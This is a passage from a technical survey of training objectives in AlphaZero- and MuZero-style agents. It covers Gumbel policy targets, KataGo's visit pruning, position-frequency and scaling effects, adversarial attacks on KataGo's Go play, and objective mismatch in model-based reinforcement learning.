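The table above assumes both values are known, but a real search has to try a move to learn its value. Suppose A and B each end the episode, with scores of 0.4 and 0.6, and the agent runs ordinary PUCT with c = 1 and untried moves at Q = 0. The first simulation goes to A because of its higher prior. A's PUCT value is then 0.4 + 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.85, and B's is 0.1. B's bonus grows with the square root of N, but the search doesn't try B until the 32nd simulation. An agent with a budget of 8 simulations never tries B, so its visit distribution is (1, 0).

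Training also moves the network towards (1, 0). Once it gets there, B has a prior of zero and no bonus, so the search never tries it, whatever the budget. The policy loss is then zero, and so is the value loss if the network predicts 0.4, because A always scores 0.4. B was the better move throughout, and training has made the standalone policy worse, lowering its average score from 0.42 to 0.40.

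Zero policy loss therefore means that the network agrees with its own search. It is evidence of good play only if the search would have found a better move had there been one. Even with root noise, B gets a visit within 8 simulations only if it receives more than about 68% of the noise, or about 98% once its prior has fallen to zero. Adding noise can also produce a worse policy when the network already plays optimally, as Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) note in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*.

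### How the Gumbel variants guarantee improvement

Danihelka and colleagues illustrate the problem with three moves worth 0, 0 and 1, to which the network gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Playing from the network alone scores 0.2 on average. An agent that tries the two most probable moves and plays the better one scores 0, so its lookahead has made it worse. Their algorithms, Gumbel AlphaZero and Gumbel MuZero, choose which moves to try at random, in a way that prevents this:

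1. For every move, the agent draws a random number g from the Gumbel distribution and adds it to the move's logit (the network's raw output, before conversion to a probability). The move with the highest sum is a random draw from the network's policy, and the top m moves are m draws without repetition.
2. The search examines only these m candidates. If the budget allows several visits to each, it uses sequential halving: it splits the budget into equal phases, visits all remaining candidates equally often in each phase, and then drops the worse half.
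3. The agent plays the remaining candidate with the highest g + logit + σ(q), where σ is any increasing function.

The proof uses the fact that the candidates always include the move with the highest g + logit, which is the move the network would have played by itself with the same random numbers. If the agent plays a different candidate, that candidate has a lower g + logit but a total at least as high, so its q must be at least as high. This holds for every draw, so it also holds on average. With two candidates in the three-move example, the winning move is among them 49% of the time, so the expected score can rise from 0.2 to as much as 0.49.

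The guarantee assumes that the candidates' values are correct. In a real search, they are estimates from a few simulations and an imperfect value network. The method removes the harm caused by how the search chooses which moves to try, but an overestimated value can still lead the agent to a worse move.

Visit counts no longer make a usable target, because, as *MiniZero* (2023) explains, the search samples too few moves. Sequential halving also gives the last two candidates the same number of visits, whichever is better. Danihelka and colleagues instead compute the target from the values:

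target = softmax(logits + σ(completed q))

The softmax function turns the sums into probabilities. For a tried move, the completed q is the search's value, and for an untried move it is the expected value of the network's policy. A tried move gains probability relative to the untried ones if its value is above that expected value and loses probability if it is below. If the search tries the first two moves of the example and finds that both are worth 0, while the policy is worth 0.2, the third move must be better, so its target probability rises even though the search never visited it. This inference depends on how accurate the estimate of 0.2 is. In practice, the algorithm estimates the policy's value by mixing the value network's prediction with the values of the tried moves.

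Danihelka and colleagues trained agents on 9×9 Go with between 2 and 200 simulations per move and tested them all with 800. MuZero failed to learn when trained with 16 simulations or fewer, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with 2. On full-size Go and chess with 400 simulations, the Gumbel variants at least matched the originals, which suggests that visit counts are an adequate target when the budget is large. Martin and Sandholm use the Gumbel MuZero search in AlphaZeroES.

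### Costly and harmless mistakes count the same

Even with a good target, cross-entropy measures only the distance between two sets of probabilities and does not include the values of the moves. Suppose the target puts all its weight on the best move in two positions, and the alternative is worse by 0.02 in the first position and by 1 in the second. A network that gives the best moves probabilities of 0.95 and 0.60 has a total policy loss of 0.56. If it plays without search, its expected regret over the two positions is 0.40. A network with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 has a higher loss, 0.65, but a regret of only 0.06, because its larger error is in the position where the two moves are almost equally good.

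Training on visit counts partly corrects this. When two moves are nearly equal in value, the search tends to divide its visits between them, so preferring the slightly worse one adds little to the loss. Anthony and colleagues compared this target with copying only the move that the search chose. They trained one network on each target, using 100,000 Hex positions searched with 10,000 simulations. The networks' error rates in predicting the search's move differed by less than one percentage point, but the network trained on visit counts was 50 ± 13 Elo stronger when both played without search, which corresponds to winning about 57% of its games against the other.

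Anthony and colleagues credit the cost-sensitivity of visit counts. The counts may also have helped by containing information about every move instead of just one. 10,000 simulations on an 81-cell board also produce much finer proportions than the few simulations per move that the Gumbel variants were designed for.

The gap between prediction and strength was wider in the 2017 AlphaGo Zero comparison, where the network trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network but played worse. The self-taught network loses accuracy on this test whenever it prefers a move that the professional did not play, even if its own move is better. High accuracy shows that a network resembles the player it imitates, which is useful only to the extent that the player is strong.

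*Single-Agent Optimization Through Policy Iteration Using Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Seify and Buro, 2020) argues that for single-agent problems, the network should copy the move with the highest value rather than the most visited one. In a two-player game, the most visited move is safer because a high value based on few simulations may mean only that the search hasn't yet found the opponent's best reply. A deterministic puzzle has no opponent, so if a simulation plays to the end and scores 3,000 points, the agent can repeat those moves and score 3,000 again. Every such result is therefore a lower bound on what the agent can achieve, however few visits the move has.

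The argument depends on simulations that reach the end of the puzzle, because a value network's estimate can exceed anything the agent could actually score and so is not a lower bound. Seify and Buro avoid this problem by training only a policy network and playing their simulations out to the end. They tested their agent on 20 standard positions of SameGame, a puzzle about clearing groups of coloured tiles, and it scored 78,072 points in total. Their parallel MCTS without a network scored 60,891, and the best published method in their comparison scored 83,050. They didn't train a version on visit counts, so the result shows that the highest-value target can work but doesn't show that it is better than visit counts.

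### KataGo removes exploration from the target

Exploration during training is useful even though most of the moves it tries are bad. Wu observed in informal tests that when noise led the search to a good move, the first evaluation of that move could be poor, and the search then abandoned it. KataGo therefore forces a minimum number of visits on every root move that has received at least one:

n_forced(a) = √(k · P(a) · Σ_b N(b))

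Here P is the prior with noise, the sum is the number of simulations so far (KataGo calls them playouts), and k is 2. A move with a prior of 0.03 gets at least 6 visits out of 600. Quadrupling the simulations doubles this minimum, so the minimum becomes a smaller share of the visits as the search grows.

The network would learn to imitate these forced visits if they stayed in the target, so KataGo prunes them after the search. It removes up to n_forced visits from each move except the most visited one, as long as the move's PUCT value stays below that of the most visited move. It then deletes any move left with a single visit. The rule removes only visits that PUCT wouldn't have made by itself.

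Suppose the reference move has a prior of 0.7, an average value of 0.5 and 500 of 600 visits. With KataGo's constant of 1.1, its PUCT value is 0.54. Another move, with a prior of 0.03, has received its 6 forced visits. If its average value is 0, pruning cuts it to one visit, where its PUCT value is still only 0.40, and then removes the move. If its average value is 0.5, its PUCT value is already 0.62 with all 6 visits, so pruning removes none of them. The policy target therefore keeps forced visits to moves that turned out well and drops most of the others.

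Wu measured the effect by repeating about two days of training without forced visits and pruning. The rating was 1,276 Elo instead of 1,329, and the full version reached 1,276 with about four-fifths of the training. The test removed both together, so it doesn't show how much pruning contributes alone.

Wu also reports from informal tests that changes to the PUCT formula can make the program stronger in matches but disrupt its training, unless something like pruning corrects the policy target. One reason may be that the standard formula reproduces the prior when all values are equal, while other formulas might not. The amount of exploration that makes a search strong isn't necessarily the amount a network should copy.

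KataGo also controls which searches become targets. It runs a full search, at first with 600 simulations, on only a quarter of its moves, and a quick search with 100 on the others. The quick searches let it finish more games, which helps the value network, but it records only fully searched positions for training. According to Wu, a small search usually stays so close to the prior that the network has little to learn from it. Using the same number of simulations on every move instead lowered KataGo's rating by 87 Elo in the same kind of test.

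### Recent changes to the target

Frankston and Howard use Grill's formula at every position in the tree as well as for the training target. Their search, RMCTS, distributes its simulations in advance according to the priors, so it can evaluate many positions in one batch. In Connect Four, Othello and Dots and Boxes, networks trained with it matched those from ordinary AlphaZero training in about a third of the time. The gain comes from speed, since RMCTS lost to ordinary MCTS at Othello by an average of 4 discs over 64 games when each side had 256 simulations. With 512 simulations against 256, it won by 7.2 discs and still took far less time. RMCTS gives untried moves a target probability of zero, so a single search can still miss the best move. But it assigns leftover simulations at random, so any move with a positive prior has some chance of a visit.

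A more direct test of a new target comes from Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*. Gumbel AlphaZero multiplies all action values by the same factor, which grows with the visit count of the most visited move. A value based on one visit therefore counts as much as a value based on fifty. Oren and colleagues give each move its own factor:

target(a) ∝ prior(a) · exp(A(a) / η(a)), with η(a) = β (τ² + σ²(a)) / τ²

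A(a) is the move's estimated advantage over the current policy's average, σ²(a) is the variance of that estimate, and β and τ² are constants. A noisy estimate has a large η and barely changes the prior. In the search, the variance of a move's value is assumed to be inversely proportional to its visit count.

On 9×9 Go, averaged over five training runs, the change raised the agent's rating by 107.8 Elo over Gumbel AlphaZero. The lead grew to 277 Elo with an added network output that predicts the value of each move, although the same addition made ordinary Gumbel AlphaZero weaker. A separate value for every move is noisier, and only the new rule discounts the noise. The new rule also guides the search, so the target may not account for the entire gain. Oren and colleagues prove that the rule is optimal for an objective that assumes independent errors with an average of zero. A value network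 that overrates a whole line of play violates that assumption, and extra visits to the line would then give a wrong value more weight.

Targets can also go out of date. An agent stores its search results and trains on them for some time, while the network that produced them keeps changing. MuZero's developers proposed repeating old searches with the current network, which is expensive. In *GEM-MPC* (2026), Serra-Gomez and Moerland instead discard stored targets that no longer look better than the current policy. Their agent controls simulated humanoid robots. Its planner has no search tree and instead samples sequences of continuous actions, giving more weight to those with higher predicted returns. The policy trains on a stored plan only if

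exp(Q(s, a_plan) / κ) ≥ average of exp(Q(s, a) / κ)

where a_plan is the planner's action, the average is over actions drawn from the current policy, Q is the current value estimate and κ is a temperature. The exponential gives extra weight to the policy's best actions, so a plan that is only as good as the policy's average action usually fails the test.

The share of targets that passed the test quickly fell below 50% and eventually reached about 20%. Serra-Gomez and Moerland aggregated returns over 13 of their 14 tasks, leaving out one whose returns are on a different scale. The agent's aggregate return was 762.5 with the test and 738.9 without it. The 95% intervals, 436 to 930 and 392 to 929, overlap almost completely, so the improvement is uncertain. Still, the agent did at least as well after ignoring most of its stored targets. Training took 9.2 hours. An earlier method, which repeats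 some of its old searches, took 14.0 hours and reached 728.0. The test relies on learned values, so if those values are too high for an old plan, the policy will go on copying it.

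## Which positions the loss counts: state frequency, model size and strength

The value loss and the policy loss are both averages over the positions in the training data. If d(s) is the share of the data that comes from position s, and ℓ(s) is the network's average loss there, training reduces

L = Σ_s d(s) ℓ(s)

The training loss weights each position by how often it comes up in training, regardless of whether it affects who wins. Suppose nine in ten training positions are simple endings, which the search plays correctly whatever the network predicts, and the rest are openings, where a misjudgement can lose the game. The endings then get 90% of the weight in the loss.

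| Positions | Share of training data | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endings | 90% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Openings | 10% | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Weighted average | | 0.21 | 0.15 |

The average loss falls by more than a quarter even though the loss on openings doubles. The improvement on endings doesn't help the agent, and the decline on openings may lose it games. If openings and endings had equal weight, the average would have risen from 0.25 to 0.35.

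### Strength grows with network size

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, measured how AlphaZero's strength depends on the size of its network. They used Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to get five marbles in a row and rotate a quarter of the board after each placement. They trained networks with between 4 and 256 neurons per hidden layer, six times for each size, and rated the agents by playing them against each other. Strength followed a power law,

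γ ∝ N^α

where N is the number of parameters and γ is defined so that an agent with strength γ₁ scores γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂) on average against one with strength γ₂. Elo is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of γ, so each tenfold increase in size adds a fixed number of Elo points. The exponent α was 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. At 0.88, a network ten times as large gains 352 Elo, and one twice as large scores about 65% against the smaller one. The trend held until the agents came close to perfect play.

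The loss on a test set showed almost none of this improvement. Neumann and Gros generated Connect Four positions by playing random moves and took the correct values and best moves from a perfect solver. As the networks grew, their value loss on these positions fell a little and then rose, so large networks had about the same value loss as small ones. The policy loss fell with size but stayed far from its minimum, and the smallest networks did worse than a uniform guess over the legal moves.

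### Common positions come first

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, counted how often each position occurred in the agents' training games and ranked the positions from most to least common. The frequencies followed Zipf's law, a pattern best known from word counts, in which the frequency of the item at rank n is proportional to 1/n^α. This α, which is separate from the scaling exponent, was between about 0.75 and 1.05 in the four games they studied. If α is 1 and there are a million different positions, the ten most common make up 20% of the data and the 900,000 rarest make up 16%.

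The law follows from the way games branch. If players choose at random among b moves each turn, and no two sequences of moves lead to the same position, there are b^t possible positions after t moves, and each occurs in one game out of b^t. The rank of a position is also roughly b^t, so its frequency is roughly the inverse of its rank, which is Zipf's law with an exponent of 1. Real rules and trained players smooth the steps in this distribution but keep its general shape.

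In Connect Four, the value loss was lowest on the most common positions and rose steadily as positions became rarer. The loss was lowest on common positions even though these are openings, which take a conventional solver far longer to solve than late positions. This pattern fits a theory of language models by Michaud and colleagues, in which a network learns separate skills in order of frequency and a larger network also learns rarer ones. That theory predicts a sharp step in loss between learned and unlearned skills, but AlphaZero's loss rose smoothly, probably because board positions have much in common.

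Neumann and Gros also compared the networks' values with a perfect solver's on positions from the agents' training games. On these positions, value loss fell clearly as the Connect Four networks grew larger and stronger, which seems to contradict the 2022 result. Both tests used the same solver and the openly released networks from the earlier work, so the main difference is the choice of positions. Random moves often lead to positions that competent players never reach. Errors there carry little weight in training and rarely affect a match. Neumann and Gros did not test this explanation directly, but it fits both results.

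The positions that occur in a match also affect how much a larger network helps. In another experiment, Neumann and Gros varied the temperature agents used to pick moves in rating matches. Below a temperature of about 0.5, the agents' chance of choosing an optimal move stayed constant, but how often each position occurred changed, and the exponent relating network size to playing strength changed with it.

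### When larger networks play worse

In Checkers and Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds around twelve pits, Elo rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Perfect play does not explain the fall, since Oware agents trained with different settings reached higher ratings.

Players remove pieces in both games, so the number of possible positions first grows and then shrinks during a game. Many games of Checkers end with two or three kings on the board, and there are only 992 ways to place one king for each side. Late positions are therefore among the most common in the training data, although they are usually easy. In Connect Four and Pentago, players only add pieces, so late positions rarely repeat.

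In Oware, the 100 most common positions are all openings, but beyond about rank 160, more than 80% are late positions. Around that rank, the value loss of all but the largest networks jumped by up to a factor of ten. The larger the network, the better it predicted late positions and the worse it predicted openings. Similarly, as the largest network trained, its average loss fell and its loss on late positions fell steadily, but its loss on openings fell, levelled off and then rose.

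Neumann and Gros argue that this trade lowers Elo because the openings matter more. Few moves are available near the end of an Oware game, so even a search without a trained network can find the best one. The losses in this analysis compare predictions with the results of the agents' own games, not a solver's values, so some of the difference between model sizes could come from how predictable those games were.

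A larger network has room for both groups of positions, so limited capacity cannot explain why it forgets the openings. Neumann and Gros propose that changing targets are the cause:

1. The network first fits the most common positions. A small network fits mainly openings, while a large one also fits many late positions.
2. As the agent improves, the typical results of its openings change. The results of nearly finished games stay the same.
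3. Changing targets can leave some neurons permanently inactive, as Sokar and colleagues found in other reinforcement learning agents, and this reduces what the network can store.
4. The small network now has a high loss and relearns the openings. The large network still has a low average loss because of its late positions, and relearning the openings would mean giving some of those up. Training can get stuck there.

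This mechanism is still a hypothesis. Removing all late turns from the training data did not fix the problem in Oware, perhaps because what the networks overfit only partly overlaps with late positions. The evidence from Checkers is weaker, since late positions come to dominate there only gradually and at very high ranks. The analysis also leaves out positions that occurred just once, which make up most distinct positions.

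Neumann and Gros had already seen large Oware networks fail in 2022, when they suspected the input format, which lists seed counts as whole numbers. They had seen the same failure in a toy problem, where large networks trained well once Neumann and Gros added AlphaGo Zero's test matches between the new network and the current one. Such matches can reject a network whose play got worse as its average loss improved.

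### Starting games from other positions

Changing where training games begin also changes which positions the loss counts. Neumann and Gros cite a chess experiment by Ruoss and colleagues, who trained networks on annotated human games. The networks solved more puzzles when every position appeared equally often in training than when positions appeared as often as they do in human play.

*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) applies a similar idea to self-play. Its method, Go-Exploit, keeps an archive of earlier positions. Each training game begins either at the normal start or at a position drawn at random from the archive. Two of Go-Exploit's four versions store positions from the games, and the other two from the search trees.

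After the same number of training steps, all four versions beat AlphaZero, winning 64% to 67% of their games in 9×9 Go and 59% to 64% in Connect Four. They also predicted the results of games from the normal start better than AlphaZero did, which is surprising because AlphaZero trains only on such games. In Go, their average value loss in these games was 0.214 to 0.241, compared with 0.293 for AlphaZero.

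Wider coverage is only one possible reason. Games that begin in the middle are shorter, so Go-Exploit finished about twice as many per training step, which gave it about twice as many independent results to learn from. The order of the four versions by value loss also did not match their order by strength. In Go, the version with the highest loss scored 53% against the version with the lowest.

Go-Exploit treats all archived positions alike, including those the agent has already mastered. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, favour positions after which the agent's evaluations were most wrong. For the position at step t of a game that ends at step T with result z, they compute

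G(s_t) = (1 / (T − t)) Σ_{i=t}^{T} (V(s_i) − z)²

where V(s_i) is the search's value for the move it chose. They call this quantity regret, but it measures prediction error and not the value lost by a bad move.

After each game, an added output of the network ranks all positions from the game and its search trees by their expected G. It ranks them because most positions have a G near zero, which makes the exact value hard to predict. The top position enters a buffer of 100 positions if its G is high enough. Half of all training games start from a position in the buffer. The chance of choosing a position is proportional to the tenth power of its G, so doubling G makes it 1,024 times as likely to be chosen. After each replay, the position's stored G moves halfway towards the new value.

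| Game | Elo gain over AlphaZero | Elo gain over Go-Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Go | 76 | 96 |
| 10×10 Othello | 70 | 50 |
| 11×11 Hex | 84 | 122 |

By the end of training, Go-Exploit had fallen behind ordinary AlphaZero in Go and Hex. Tsai and colleagues suggest that random restarts help early on, when the agent can still learn from most positions, and become wasteful later. However, Go-Exploit did better than AlphaZero against independent programs in all three games, so which of the two ranks higher depends on the opponent. The regret-guided agent came first in both comparisons.

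Regret-guided training also improved a network that had almost stopped learning. Tsai and colleagues took a strong 9×9 Go network that won 69.3% of its games against a KataGo network of the same size, and trained it further with each method. Regret-guided training raised the win rate to 78.2%. Ordinary training reached 70.2% and Go-Exploit 69.2%, both within the margin of error of the original win rate.

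The average G of buffered positions in Go fell from 0.655 when they entered to 0.296 when they left, which Tsai and colleagues interpret as the agent correcting its mistakes. Part of the fall would happen without any learning, because a position can enter the buffer after one unlucky game and have a lower G after the next. A position with a large prediction error also isn't necessarily important. If a position is won and lost equally often, the best prediction is 0 and the squared error is 1 every time, however well the agent plays it. The method gives more weight to unpredictable positions, which overlap only partly with the positions where better play would raise the score.

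### Positions that self-play rarely reaches

A position that never occurs in training has no weight in the loss, so a network can misjudge it badly without being penalized. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes how such positions were found by training an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker used AlphaZero-style training but learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

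The attacker got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captured the whole group. It won 97% of its games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than any human. With 10 million simulations per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs. KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Its prediction error was far higher in these games than in self-play, so the average self-play loss did not reveal the weakness.

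In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. At that share, even completely wrong predictions, each with a squared error of 4, would add only about 0.003 to the average value loss. The change was still enough to stop the original attacker, which lost all 50 test games against a May 2023 network using 32 simulations per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of its games against that network using 4,096 simulations per move.

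Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own, with the share of special starting positions raised to a few tenths of a percent. For the second, they trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds, and KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer instead of the usual convolutional network, in case the convolutional design was causing the vulnerability. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

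| Defended program | Attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | KataGo needlessly gives up two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring-shaped group | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring-shaped group | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ring-shaped group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | ring-shaped group | 65,536 | 78% |

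The defences make attacks harder, and so does more search. According to the project page *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won only 27% when KataGo used 65,536 simulations.

Adding the missing positions to the training data only partly solved the problem. After nine rounds, KataGo lost just a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against, but new attackers succeeded by changing the size of the ring or the stones inside it. Humans find these variants about equally easy to defend against, but the network had learned particular examples rather than the general rule. The vision transformer also failed, so convolutional networks can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely one, because an agent that meets only copies of itself is unlikely to explore such positions.

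In ordinary play, KataGo is still far ahead of humans. *Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. By contrast, one of Wang's co-authors used the ring attack to beat a KataGo program that had a nine-stone head start. Evidence on the newest networks is only anecdotal. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that the former champion Ke Jie said in an August 2026 livestream that people can still beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing chaotically, even after giving the programs nine stones.

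## Objective mismatch and the general problem of optimising a proxy

AlphaZero is given the rules of its game, so its search uses the exact position that follows each move. A robot or video-game agent usually has to learn a model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and then plans with that model. The model has its own loss, and lowering that loss may also fail to raise the score.

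Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this problem its name. Objective mismatch arises when someone optimises one quantity in the hope of improving another that is often uncorrelated with it. In the agents they studied, training chooses the model parameters θ that make the recorded transitions most likely, and control chooses the actions with the highest predicted reward:

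training: max over θ of Σ_i log p_θ(s′_i | s_i, a_i)

control: max over a_t, …, a_{t+T} of E[Σ_i r(s_i, a_i)]

The training objective does not include the reward, so an error about a state the agent has no reason to visit can reduce the likelihood as much as an error at the moment that decides the episode.

Theory offers some support for training on likelihood. The survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gives a bound on how far the return predicted by the model can be from the real return:

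√2 γ R_max / (1 − γ)² · (√ε_M + 2√ε_π)

Here ε_M is the model's average KL divergence from the real environment on the training data, ε_π bounds the divergence between the policy under evaluation and the policy that collected the data, and R_max is the largest reward. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, no return exceeds 100. Yet even for an unchanged policy, the bound guarantees an error below 1 only if ε_M is below about 5 × 10⁻⁹. The agent also has to change its policy to improve, which raises ε_π and loosens the bound further.

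### Accurate models that control badly

Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models for cartpole, a simulated task where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and 2,400 for half-cheetah, where it makes a simulated two-legged body run. They compared each model's likelihood with the reward the agent earned by planning with it. On data from expert runs, the agent tended to earn more reward with models that had a higher likelihood. The relation weakened as the data covered more of the state space, and they found no clear trend on data from the whole space.

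The same study also tracked cartpole models during training. Validation loss was still falling slowly after 500 passes through the data. Reward peaked at a very different time from when the loss was lowest, so stopping training at the lowest loss would not have produced the best controller.

Lambert and colleagues also tested whether a model could become worse for control without becoming less likely. They took a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to make the reward as low as possible, with a large penalty if the likelihood fell. They used CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that needs no gradient of the reward. The reward dropped to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. The altered model led to nearly the same planned actions as the original except for a brief peak around step 25, which was enough to spoil the episode. Ordinary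 training doesn't look for such models, so the test shows only that they exist very close to a good one.

One remedy for objective mismatch is to weight each training example in proportion to e^(−d), where d is its distance from the nearest point on an expert's trajectory. The model then uses more of its capacity on states that matter for the task. This improved cartpole performance with small datasets, but the results varied more with larger ones. Training data too close to the expert's path made the agent worse, because the model had not been trained on the states the agent reached after a small mistake. The method also requires an expert trajectory, which is usually what the agent is supposed to find.

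### A model that predicts only what the search uses

MuZero takes a different approach, which is to leave most of the environment out of the model. It turns the observation into a hidden state, a list of numbers with no prescribed meaning. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action and returns a reward and the next hidden state. A prediction function gives the move probabilities and value that the search needs. In training, MuZero applies the model K times along the actions the agent really took, and compares each prediction with what the agent recorded at that step:

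L_t = Σ_{k=0}^{K} [ℓ_r(u_{t+k}, r_k) + ℓ_v(z_{t+k}, v_k) + ℓ_p(π_{t+k}, p_k)] + c‖θ‖²

The three terms compare predicted rewards with actual rewards, predicted values with value targets, and predicted move probabilities with visit distributions. The last two have the same role as in AlphaZero's planning loss. Schrittwieser and colleagues used K = 5. The formula does not require the hidden state to reproduce the screen or the board, so the model can ignore a moving cloud in the background if it affects neither rewards nor which moves are good.

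The idea behind this is value equivalence. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) explains that two models are equivalent for a set of policies and value functions if they give the same Bellman updates, meaning the same sums of expected reward and discounted next value. A model that is equivalent to the real environment in this sense may be wrong about everything else. Adding policies to the set leaves fewer equivalent models, so a model that is good enough for the agent's current policy may be wrong about a better one. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) analyses MuZero in these terms and shows that a simplified form of its loss is an upper bound on the error in value equivalence.

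In Go, MuZero matched AlphaZero's search with the real rules even with about 10 seconds of thinking time per move, a hundred times as much as in training. On Atari games, more search helped only slightly, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model is less accurate on Atari.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured the accuracy of MuZero's learned model on Cart Pole, the spacecraft-landing task Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. Predictions were almost exact for one or two steps ahead, but errors grew with the number of steps, even when the model evaluated the agent's own policy within the horizon used in training. Errors were largest for action sequences that the agent rarely chose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies the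 agent learned later. More search in such a model may not find the better policy, because the model doesn't predict that it is better.

He and colleagues then tested planning. To isolate the model's effect, they replaced the value network with random play inside the model. When the search gave every action the same prior, it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the learned prior and enough simulations, the search beat the standalone policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though not in Breakout. The prior directs the search towards familiar actions, for which the model is more accurate. The pull towards the prior therefore protects the search when the model is unreliable, even though it slows learning when the search has correct values.

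MuZero's loss narrows the gap between training loss and score by leaving out details that don't affect decisions. Some gap remains because the loss averages prediction errors over the agent's past behaviour, while the score depends on the moves the search picks, including unfamiliar ones.

Models with random outcomes have a further problem, which Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*. Suppose a move leads to a win (value 1) with probability 0.6 and to a defeat (value 0) otherwise. The model predicts a win with probability q, and the training loss is the squared difference between one outcome sampled from the model and one real outcome. The expected loss is the probability that the two outcomes differ, which is 0.6 − 0.2q. The correct model, with q = 0.6, has an expected loss of 0.48, but minimising the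 loss produces a worse model that always predicts a win, with an expected loss of 0.40.

Voelcker and colleagues subtract the variance of the model's own predictions, here q(1 − q), which moves the minimum to q = 0.6. MuZero-style training also uses this loss to learn values. The correction makes those values right only on average, so they recommend a separate value loss as well. The correction clearly improved agents with a MuZero-style loss on simulated humanoid tasks, but it mattered less for a simulated dog. The original MuZero avoids this bias because its model is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under continuity assumptions, a deterministic model can give correct one-step values even in a random environment.

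### Families of remedies

Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 papers on objective mismatch and sorted the remedies into four families:

- Distribution correction adjusts for training on the wrong data. If the model produces a trajectory twice as often as the real environment does, for example, the trajectory gets half the weight in estimates of the return.
- Control as inference treats both learning the model and choosing actions as one problem of probability, and derives the objectives for both from it.
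- Value equivalence trains the model to give correct values, as MuZero does. It is the most common family.
- Differentiable planning writes the planner as a program through which gradients can pass, so that the model and the policy can train on the same objective.

*Mismatched No More*, by Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), is an example of control as inference. They point out that a policy may seek out the few states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong, so the return predicted by the model can be too high. They wanted a single objective for model and policy that never exceeds the real return. Let p be the distribution of trajectories τ in the real environment, q their distribution in the model, and R the return, which must be positive. The argument starts from the inequality

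log E_p[R] ≥ E_q[log R + log p(τ) − log q(τ)]

The right-hand side rewards trajectories with high returns and penalises those that are more common in the model than in reality. The full version spreads both parts over the steps of the episode:

r̃ = (1 − γ) log r + log(p/q) − (1 − γ) log(1 − γ)

In this formula, p and q are the probabilities of a single transition. For every model and policy, the discounted sum of r̃, averaged over trajectories in the model, is a lower bound on the logarithm of the expected return. Raising this average therefore raises the guaranteed minimum for the expected return, although the actual value may be much higher.

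The model that maximises the bound is optimistic rather than accurate. Suppose two trajectories are equally likely and have returns of 3 and 1, so the expected return is 2. With an accurate model, the bound equals log 1.73. A model that gives the better trajectory a probability of 75% raises the bound to log 2, which is the log of the true expected return. The bound remains valid despite the model's optimism because it includes a penalty for unrealistic trajectories.

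In practice the agent doesn't know p, so Eysenbach and colleagues estimate the ratio p/q by training a classifier to tell real transitions from the model's. The guarantee holds only if the classifier is perfect, and their working algorithm also departs from the theory in other ways. It performed about as well as earlier model-based methods and did better on some tasks where exploration is hard.

### Which prediction errors matter

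In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) kept the amount of prediction error fixed and changed only which parts of the state it affected. They built a small grid world where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the twelve numbers that describe the state matter for this task, and the other six describe distractions, such as a colour and an object that moves at random. The researchers started with a perfect model, added noise to one group or the other, and ran the same planner with each version.

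| Noise added to | Total prediction error | Success |
|---|---|---|
| distractions only | 0.151 | 97% |
| mainly relevant parts | 0.152 | 37% |

Across 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for error on the relevant parts alone. Which parts were relevant depended on the task. Errors about the colour became harmful when it determined which of two goals was safe.

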